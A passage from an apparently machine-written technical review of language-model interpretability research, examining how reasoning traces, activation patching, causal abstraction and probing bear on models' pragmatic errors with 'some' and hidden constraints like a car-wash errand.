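If the pragmatic reading appears early and then disappears, stopping the model early might preserve it. Kou and colleagues did this only for questions about what the speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes, taking the answer after the first 128 tokens. On those questions, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. With an instruction tailored to the task, accuracy reached only 3.5% and 2.6%, respectively.

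With the remedy, the better model still gets about four in five of these questions wrong. Accuracy on literal questions didn't fall, because the rule is never applied to them. The rule also identifies the type of question from its template, which would be harder in ordinary conversation. Averaged over all the questions about meaning and logic, the gain was 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points from the tailored instruction. Switching thinking off for the same questions would be a simpler remedy and a useful comparison, because Qwen3-8B gives far more pragmatic answers without thinking than after it.

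### Thinking about hidden constraints

Thinking usually makes a model drop an unstated meaning of "some". Li, Krishnan and Padman report the opposite for hidden constraints, where thinking makes models apply a requirement even when it is absent.

They tested four prompts on ten models, using the active and removed versions of their scenarios. The prompts asked the model to reason step by step, list preconditions, break down the goal, or imagine that the tempting option was unavailable. They report the changes in accuracy on active questions and in the bias index (active minus removed accuracy). Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in accuracy on removed questions. The table shows averages in percentage points.

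| Prompt | Active questions | Bias index | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | +1.2 | +47.5 | −46.3 |
| List preconditions | +4.3 | +42.3 | −38.0 |
| Break down the goal | +3.4 | +45.8 | −42.4 |
| Imagine the option unavailable | +2.0 | +43.6 | −41.6 |

Each of the four prompts lowered average accuracy over both versions by at least 16 points, but a study that tested only the active questions would have found that all four helped slightly. No prompt improved any model's active accuracy without also raising its bias index.

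Li, Krishnan and Padman also gave four reasoning models budgets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 thinking tokens. Even at the smallest budget, the bias index was far above its value without thinking, rising from 0.28 to 0.85 in Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.03 to 0.57 in GPT-5.4. Larger budgets changed it by no more than another 0.05.

This flat result is hard to interpret, because setting a thinking budget doesn't guarantee a trace of that length. The four models received their budgets through different provider settings, some of which specify effort levels rather than token counts. Providers may also impose a minimum. Kou and colleagues, for instance, could not set Gemini 2.5 Pro below 128 thinking tokens. If a provider raised the smallest budgets to its minimum or ignored the setting, the model may have produced traces of similar length at several nominal budgets. Showing that extra thinking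 makes no difference would require comparing the actual trace lengths.

The jump is also suspiciously large. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on removed questions fell from 60% without thinking to below 10% with it. If that is right, a capable model recommended the cautious option in more than nine out of ten cases where nothing called for it. Grading errors could produce the same pattern. Qwen3-32B alone graded all the answers to the four prompts, and Li, Zhang and colleagues showed that a grader given the wrong background can reject nearly every correct answer to a removed question. Having people grade a sample of the answers to removed questions, with and without thinking, would show how much of the fall is real.

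### Does mentioning the constraint cause the answer?

Li, Krishnan and Padman explain these results by proposing that the prompt makes the model mention the constraint, and that mentioning it makes the model choose the cautious answer. They support this with the *mediated share*, the fraction of correct answers in which the model mentions the constraint. It was between 91% and 99% for every combination of model and prompt.

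Such high shares are nearly inevitable when a model mentions the constraint in almost every answer. If p is the share of all answers with a mention, a is accuracy with a mention and b is accuracy without one, then

mediated share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model mentions the constraint in 92.8% of its answers. If mentioning it doesn't affect accuracy, a equals b and the mediated share is also 92.8%. If answers with a mention are much more accurate (90% against 40%), the share rises only to 96.7%. If they are much less accurate (50% against 90%), the share is still 87.7%. The measure therefore depends mostly on how often the model mentions the constraint, which ranged from 84% to 96% in these experiments.

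The difference in accuracy between answers with and without a mention, 34 to 64 points, is more informative. But Li, Krishnan and Padman observed which answers contained a mention and did not control it. The answer may cause the mention if the model selects driving first and then generates the explanation that the car has to be there. Easy scenarios could also produce both more mentions and more correct answers.

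Another problem is that the method for detecting mentions looks for words shared with a written statement of the constraint, so "the car doesn't need to be there" could count as a mention even though it correctly dismisses the constraint.

A researcher would have to add or remove the mention to test the proposed chain. One could insert "the car has to be at the car wash" into the trace and let the model finish its reasoning, then repeat this with a neutral sentence of similar length as a control.

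### Changing the text and the hidden states of one model

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on traces in this way, although not on a pragmatic task. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, wrote a trace and chose to go left, right, up or down.

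They first cut the traces at many points and measured the model's preference among the four moves. The probability of its eventual choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. The second half of a trace therefore often did little to change the choice, though different text there might have changed it.

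The main text experiment combined the grid from one decision with part of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed trace an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. The grid still had some influence. With nine tenths of a trace in place, the model followed the trace 98.5% of the time when it matched the original move and 68.9% of the time when it came from the other decision.

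A single sentence could have a similar effect. Okcu and colleagues added "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is", followed by the model's second choice. The model always switched to that move if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

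These results show that the model uses what is written in its trace, but not that it follows the reasoning there. The inserted sentence names a move, and the experimenters asked for a move immediately afterwards, so the model could have copied it without checking it against the grid. A sentence such as "the cell above is a wall" would test reasoning better, because the model would have to work out what the sentence implies for the move.

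Okcu and colleagues then edited hidden states at the last 12 tokens of the trace. A classifier predicted how settled the model's choice was from these states, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steering the states towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than steering by the same amount in a random direction. Replacing the full states at all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

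The text edits were far more effective, but the comparison is uneven. The median trace had about 1,480 tokens, and replacing the hidden states of 12 tokens at one layer leaves the other tokens' states available to later layers through attention. A text edit affects the hidden states at every layer. So Okcu and colleagues say their result doesn't prove that the model ignores the information in the states they replaced. The same caution applies to the patch at layer 20 that barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's answers about hidden constraints.

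### What the belief-action gap measures

Okcu and colleagues also measured the *belief-action gap* that the study's title refers to. They used probes to estimate where the model "believes" it is in the grid, and inferred from its past moves how much it values each state. The gap is the expected value the model gives up by choosing its actual move over the best single move under the estimated beliefs. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the estimated beliefs became less certain. The researchers conclude that reasoning brings actions more into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

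The estimates are too weak to support much of this. On unseen states, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would give 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have shrunk because the second set of values describes the model's moves better rather than because the model acted more consistently.

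A simpler result doesn't depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. This resembles recommending a walk to the car wash while noting that the car has to be there. Because the three cases were selected as examples, they show that this can happen but not how often.

### Editing an intermediate result

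In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested edits whose consequences the model had to work out. In one of their four tasks, the model graded a chemistry answer by marking a list of items true or false and then adding up the points. The researchers changed an item and asked for the grade again. Because the grade can be calculated from the list, they could check whether the model had followed the edit.

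The experiments covered 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode was switched off, so the intermediate results were short structured outputs rather than free-form traces. The table shows averages across all 12 models.

| Task | What the researchers edited | Answer matched before the edit | Answer matched after the edit | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
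| Grading chemistry answers | Items in the marking list | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | A database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | A value in a step-by-step record | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The "both" column can't exceed the "before" column, and it will usually be lower if models make occasional mistakes. Somov and colleagues nevertheless focus on the drop between the two, which they treat as a sign that models ignore edits. On the chemistry task, Qwen3-32B matched its own list 85% of the time, the edited list 86% of the time, and both 75% of the time. This is a 10-point drop, even though the model was just as consistent after the edit as before it. On the table task, models were on average more consistent after the edit.

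Comparing "before" with "after" is fairer, and it still shows large failures on two tasks. The clearest is in predicting program output, where the largest Qwen model matched its own record 74% of the time but the edited one only 17%. The model didn't need the record, because it could calculate the output directly from the program. Many of the edits also introduced an error into a correct record. In those cases, a model that kept its answer failed to follow the edit but still gave the program's true output.

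Models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. Corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those questions were probably harder, so the difference may not mean that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

When Somov and colleagues let a tool calculate the final answer, the model only had to copy the edited list into the tool, and the gap nearly disappeared, usually falling below 3 points. This suggests some failures came from difficulty with the calculation. The tool also prevented the model from answering directly from the original question, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned to rely on the list.

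Telling models to trust the edited text had mixed effects. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest instruction raised the share that matched both times from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claim checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised the share further on chemistry, to 73%, but on claim checking it reached only 29%, still below the original 31%.

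### Is the trace the cause of the answer?

Okcu and colleagues could redirect a model with one sentence, while Somov and colleagues found that models often kept their answers after an edit. The results probably differ because a model can simply copy an answer that a sentence names, but has to recalculate when an item is altered. The prompts in Somov and colleagues' tasks also often offered another way to reach the original answer.

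The prompt can therefore affect the answer both directly and through the trace. The relative strength of these two effects may differ between tasks, so a successful edit in a grid world is weak evidence about how a model interprets "some".

The stated reason may also influence the answer less than the words around it. Suppose a trace reads, "The car has to be there, so drive", and deleting that sentence changes the answer to "walk". The model might have used the requirement, or it might have copied the word "drive". To find out which, a researcher could insert only "the car has to be at the destination" into traces for the car-wash and gift-card questions and let the model continue. The sentence is true for the car wash and should favour driving. It is false for the gift card, so a model that checks the trace against the question should still recommend walking. If the model recommends driving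 in both cases, the trace influences its answer, but the model isn't checking whether the trace is true.

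## What an intervention result does and does not prove

When an edit to a hidden state changes a model's answer, the later layers must respond to that edit. Researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that the model relies on the same information, in the same way, when it runs without the edit. Since 2023, critics have described several ways in which the first claim can be true and the second false.

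### A patch can open a pathway the model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch along a single direction can change a model's answer through a part of the model that normally does nothing.

Two numbers are enough to see how. Suppose part of a hidden state works like this:

- The first number is +1 for the car wash and −1 for the gift card, but later layers ignore it.
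- The second number is 0 for both prompts. Later layers would add 3 nats to "drive" for each unit of it, but it never changes.

This part of the model has no influence on the answer. Copying both numbers from the car-wash run into the gift-card run changes the state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but the gap does not change.

Suppose we now copy only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The donor's dot product with this direction is 1 and the recipient's is −1, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the state becomes (0, 1). The second number now has a value that neither prompt produces, and the gap rises by 3 nats. The diagonal component varies with the errand because it includes the first number, and it affects the answer because it includes the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first number *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

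Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model is given text about Mary and John going to a shop, then an unfinished sentence in which John gives milk to someone, and has to supply the name "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the components that do this, and the MLP block in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order to try to make the model favour "John". The table shows how much of the preference for "Mary" each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model favours "John" on average.

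| What they copied | From the MLP block in layer 8 | From the whole hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Intervening on one direction in the MLP block had a far larger effect than intervening on the entire block, and most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. The direction in the hidden state kept its effect under the same check, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a genuine representation. The MLP block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect its output, which leaves plenty of room for misleading directions. The researchers found such directions even after replacing the block's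 weights with random ones.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the direction in the MLP block as a failure to find anything, because it changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. In their own replication, a direction in the hidden state changed about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that a component that removes almost half of the model's preference for an answer matters even if it rarely reverses the answer alone, because three such components together would reverse it.

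The reply is aimed mainly at the check in the table's last row. It uses a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Patching the third number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching from the same run along the diagonal of the first two numbers instead changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which also gives 5.

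Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as genuine and the diagonal as misleading. But when Wu and colleagues removed the ignored part from the third number's direction, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the check would wrongly reject that direction.

That result depends on the vector's length, because the calculation removes the ignored part and patches with the shorter vector that remains. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a patch along the line through the remaining part, so the length shouldn't matter. Under that definition, the output is 5 again. However, the misleading diagonal also passes with an output of 5, because only one direction affects this network's output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

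### Later tests of the argument

In 2025 the debate broadened from particular directions to whether the patched state could occur in the model at all. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first number of the first point with the second number of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures from natural states with several common methods, including DAS. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. Whether a departure is harmless can depend on the claim being tested, since one that doesn't affect the final answer may still mislead a researcher about the layers in between.

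In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the problem measurable by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Liu and Chen then switched them off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

On a pronoun task, an unnatural-looking state was a poor warning sign that a patch used a planted pathway. Two common measures of distance from natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying such patches, where 0.5 is chance. These patches often looked more natural than the others.

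A check on later layers worked better. It forces every neuron in those layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

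In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes on a grammar task relied on it when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. The danger therefore seems greatest for trained directions. Li, Krishnan and Padman's repair test is less open to this objection because they copied whole states that the model had produced itself, though a natural state can still be out of place in another prompt.

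### No effect does not mean no role

Ablation can also understate a component's contribution. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that disabling a component can activate normally idle backups in later layers. Suppose a head adds 3 nats to "drive", and disabling it makes a later head add an extra 2.8 nats. The gap falls by only 0.2 nats, so the first head looks irrelevant.

Ablation correctly shows that the model doesn't need this head to give its answer, but the head may still contribute in an ordinary run. A researcher can measure that contribution by ablating the head while holding the later heads at their pre-ablation values. In the example, the gap then falls by the full 3 nats.

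Testing components one at a time may also miss a role that is spread across many of them. Wu and colleagues looked for the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that carry the order of the two names. A direction trained on any single head produced the intended answer 0% of the time, and one trained on the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time. The researchers concluded that the full information requires all the heads.

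### The best place to edit need not be where the information is

Meng and colleagues, who used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, also edited facts by changing the weights of one MLP block. The edit has the form

W_new = W + abᵀ

When the block receives an input resembling b, it now adds a to its output. With suitable a and b, the model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

A successful edit does not prove that the edited block stored the fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits also work in layers where tracing suggests the fact isn't stored. The formula helps explain this, because the edit adds a new response to the subject's name without needing to locate the old one. Makelov and colleagues showed that edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble patches along one direction, and that these patches stop working without the part that later weights do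 not pass on.

This criticism applies only to the inference about storage, not to editing as a way to change a model. Makelov and colleagues note that an edit is supposed to alter the model, so creating a new pathway is a legitimate way to do it.

A pragmatic error can also be corrected at a layer that did not cause it. Suppose a model loses information about the errand at layer 10. A researcher could still correct the answer by adding a push towards "drive" at layer 25 whenever the prompt mentions a car wash, even though layer 25 played no part in the error. For the same reason, the layer at which a patch best removed the Knobe effect is weak evidence of where fine-tuning introduced it.

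### Causal abstraction, a stricter standard

*Causal abstraction* sets out what a case for a proposed explanation would require. A researcher writes the explanation as a small program with named variables and states which part of the network plays the role of each variable. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher then replaces one variable's value in the program with its value from a second input, makes the same replacement in the matching part of the network, and compares the program's output with the network's.

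The network half of this procedure is activation patching. What the program adds is a definite prediction for every swap. For the car wash, two candidate programs might be:

- **A rule.** If the object has to be at the destination, drive. Otherwise walk if it is near and drive if it is far.
- **A weighing.** Give walking a score that falls with distance. If the object has to be there, subtract a fixed amount. Walk if the result is positive.

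An interchange intervention could swap "the object has to be there" from a car-wash question into a question about fetching coffee 10 metres away. The rule predicts "drive", while the weighing predicts "walk" if the fixed amount is smaller than the score for such a short distance. The distance sweeps by Li, Zhang and colleagues favour the weighing as a description of how most of their models answer. The intervention would test whether any part of the hidden state holds the requirement as a separate variable.

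DAS searches for that part. In the notation of Grant and colleagues, slightly simplified, the patched state is

h_new = W⁻¹((I − D)W h_recipient + D W h_donor)

The matrix W translates hidden states into new coordinates, and D selects the coordinates that stand for the variable. I is the identity matrix, so I − D selects the rest. The formula combines the variable's coordinates from the donor with all others from the recipient, then translates the result back. Training adjusts W to make the program's predicted answers more probable and leaves the model unchanged. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the program's predicted answer.

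A high score means little if the program is trivial. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that the result fits a dummy program that returns the donor's answer, which would fit any model that gives answers. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. Copying a state from a question that includes the constraint into one that omits it is likewise a weak test, because the dummy program also predicts "drive".

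As Wu and colleagues put it, even a score of 100% shows only that the program is a faithful account of the network under the interventions the researcher performed. Other interventions might still reveal a difference between the program and the network.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

In the toy network, patching the third number always gives the donor's output, and so does patching the diagonal of the first two. Both patches pass every interchange test, but they act on different routes from input to output. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which contains the input in more than one place.

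Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in the toy network is artificial, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer lets the diagonal take over the third number's role. In a real transformer, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components, such as an MLP block and the hidden state that bypasses it. This is a reason to prefer one explanation, but it comes from the model's architecture and judgements of plausibility rather than from the patching results.

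Sutter and colleagues concluded more generally in 2025 that almost any algorithm will fit any network if the mapping between hidden states and program variables can be complicated enough. Such a mapping can compute the variables itself. For example, it could identify from the hidden state exactly which prompt the model received, calculate whatever variable the program needs, and, after a swap, pick a hidden state that leads to the predicted answer. The score would be perfect even if the model had never represented that variable.

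Allowing only simple mappings, such as the linear ones in DAS, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Sutter and colleagues report that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. As a control, a researcher could fit the same kind of mapping to a rival program, or to a network with random weights. If the score is just as high, the original match is no evidence for the program.

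### Easy to read, but not simply added up

Another difficulty is that a linear probe can detect a property whose effect on the model's answer is highly nonlinear.

Suppose a model chooses between options labelled A and B, and its hidden state contains a number that is +1 if the car has to be there and −1 if it doesn't. A probe can then read the requirement perfectly. Increasing the number pushes the model towards "drive", which is option A in half of the questions and option B in the other half. The average effect on the preference for A is therefore zero, even though the requirement influences the model's preference in every question.

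Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) make a related claim about instructions in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, including deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no. They saved the hidden state at the last token of an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym," and copied it into a run with a filler token and the adjective but no instruction. If the right answer became more likely, the copied state must have contained information about the task.

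A linear probe distinguished the instructions with over 98% accuracy. Yet copying states at two layers together often helped more than the combined gains from copying each alone. The researchers call this *superadditivity* and conclude that testing components one at a time can underestimate their importance.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the main measure Bigoulaeva and colleagues use can suggest that two patches interact when their effects simply add. That measure is the *reciprocal rank* of the right answer, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. Suppose the right answer is in second place, 3 nats behind the leader, and each patch narrows the gap by 2 nats. Either patch alone leaves the answer second, but both together move it to first, so the separate effects on reciprocal rank are zero and the joint effect is 0.5. Bigoulaeva and colleagues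 saw a similar pattern in the answer's raw logit, but they warn that a patch can raise that logit by raising every token's logit. Measuring the difference between two answers' logits would avoid both problems.

The pattern also varies between tasks. In the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked best for the question of whether an animal can fly, with a gain of 0.05. Neither layer alone was among the ten best choices, which all gained at least 0.02. For antonyms, layer 3 alone gained 0.14, as much as any pair.

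The statistical test does not support the claim. It scores each example 1 if the joint effect was at least the sum of the separate effects and 0 if not. Judging by the published values, the average score seems to have been compared with 50 instead of 0.5. Since the average can't exceed 1, that comparison would give tiny p-values whatever the data. Working backwards from the published value for layers 3 and 7 suggests that only about 39 of 100 examples met the condition.

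Patching two layers could still plausibly change answers when patching one does not, because later tokens can attend to the instruction's position at every layer. This is another reason not to conclude much from the single-layer patch that left GPT-OSS-20B's answers unchanged.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads were active after different instructions. For three of the instructions, the pattern was nearly identical in the first few layers and then diverged. They infer that the stored instruction selects which later components handle the question. A hidden constraint might work similarly, by changing how later layers process the distance instead of adding a fixed amount to "drive". The sweeps are compatible with this, because the errand's effect in Qwen3-8B depended on the distance and was much larger at 10 metres than on average.

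### A worked test: constraint or answer?

Two hypotheses remain after the repair test on Qwen3-14B. The copied state may have carried either the constraint or the finished answer. Four variations of the test would help to distinguish between them.

Suppose the recipient prompt is "I want to get my car washed. The car wash is 50 metres away. The car has grey seats. Should I walk or drive?" The original donor prompt replaces the neutral sentence about the seats with one of the same token length that says the car has to be at the car wash. The original patch copies the last token's state at one layer from the donor to the recipient and moves the answer towards "drive". The entries below are predictions, not findings.

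| Variation | If the patch carries the constraint | If the patch carries the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Donor from another scenario: a hired bicycle has to go back to the shop, and the right answer is "cycle" | Moves towards "drive" | Doesn't move towards "drive" |
| Donor with the same answer but no constraint: "Which word is longer, 'walk' or 'drive'?" | Doesn't move towards "drive" | Moves towards "drive" |
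| Earlier position: the end of the added sentence, before the choice appears | Moves towards "drive" | Little or no change |
| Only one direction, which tracks the constraint whatever the right answer is | Keeps much of the original effect | Loses most of the original effect |

With the bicycle, a move towards "drive" would be more informative than no change, because the patch could carry a constraint and still fail if the model encodes "bring the bicycle" and "bring the car" in unrelated ways.

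The answer to the word-length question is "drive" for a reason unrelated to travel. A donor question about a distant café would be worse, because the copied state might carry the long distance, which is a reason to drive. As a control, the researcher should also use a second donor that asks for the shorter word. If the first donor shifts the model towards "drive" and the second towards "walk", the patch is transferring the donor's answer. If both shift it the same way, the copied state is probably just disturbing the model.

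At the earlier position, the model hasn't yet processed the choice, although it might predict one. Presenting labelled options afterwards, in random order, would ensure that it can't have already selected a label. An effect of intervening there would show that the constraint can reach the answer from that position, but not that the last token's state still carries the constraint many layers later.

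The last variation needs a direction that doesn't encode "drive", so the researcher should train it on scenarios in which the constraint favours different answers, and then test it on new ones. A large effect isn't enough to validate the direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state moves the gap by 2 nats and copying one direction moves it by 6, copying the rest of the state must move it by about −4. Training that rewards a larger effect will find directions like this one.

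In a film-review task with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction in the final hidden state moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the input's real effect, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine had a larger effect than the whole hidden state, at 140.7% against 123.6%. In the worked test, a direction that produces 90% of the whole-state effect would be better evidence than one that produces 300%.

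The hypotheses are compatible. If the bicycle and the word-length question both move the answer towards "drive", the state contains both a constraint and an answer. This is quite likely at a layer where the model is using the constraint to compute the answer.

### Where the evidence on pragmatic errors agrees and clashes

Several kinds of evidence suggest that models contain information that their answers don't reflect. The clearest comes from negated statements. Before fine-tuning, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the models' answers did not. The evidence from hidden constraints is weaker because the probes may have relied on differences in wording. Behaviour provides some independent support, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recommended walking while writing that the car had to be at the car wash.

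"Present but unused" is too strong a description of hidden constraints. In the distance sweeps, the errand shifted the preference towards "drive" in all seven models. The models were therefore using the constraint, or at least something about the errand, but its effect was usually too weak to make "drive" the preferred answer. The patching result in Qwen3-14B also fits this explanation, since later layers responded strongly once they received a state from a prompt that stated the constraint.

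The two kinds of evidence conflict for GPT-OSS-20B. Li, Krishnan and Padman concluded that its later layers don't read the constraint, because their patch moved the gap by only 0.07 nats. In the sweeps by Li, Zhang and colleagues, changing the errand moved the same model's gap by 2.0 nats on average. Both measurements can be correct, since Li, Krishnan and Padman may have measured the gap before the model was ready to answer. The sweeps are better evidence on whether the errand affects the answer, because they changed the whole input and measured a clear preference. Running the patch with the "Final:" marker from the sweeps would show whether the conflict is real.

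Evidence from more than one method supports competition between cues. The sweeps show it in the answers, and the study of misleading code comments followed one such cue through the hidden states. Other components can also together outweigh attention heads that favour the right number of brackets. But these results come from three different tasks, and no experiment has yet followed the distance and the errand separately through the same model, so the two may not compete inside the network as they do in the answers.

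Longer reasoning appears to have opposite effects on what models infer beyond the literal text. It makes most models stop taking "some" to imply "not all", but it makes them apply hidden constraints even where none exist. The contrast may be partly a measurement error, because an automatic grader may have exaggerated the second effect. Insisting on a nonexistent constraint is a mistake, whereas reading "some" literally is defensible.

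A model may give extra weight to whatever its trace states explicitly, which would explain both the literal reading of "some" and the cautious action on errands. Traces about "some" tend to discuss what the sentence strictly entails, which favours the literal reading, while traces about errands tend to list preconditions, which favours the cautious action. In the grid-world experiments, inserting a single sentence often changed the next move, which shows that written text can have this much influence in at least one model.

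For "some", the experiment with fixed opening sentences partly tests this account. Opening with a sentence about the speaker's intent restored the pragmatic reading in Qwen3.5-9B but had much less effect in Qwen3-8B. The matching experiment for hidden constraints would use both the car-wash and the gift-card questions, starting one trace with a sentence about what the errand requires and another with a sentence about which requirements don't apply. If the account is right, the first opening should make the model wrongly recommend driving more often for the gift card, and the second should make it wrongly recommend walking more often for the car wash.
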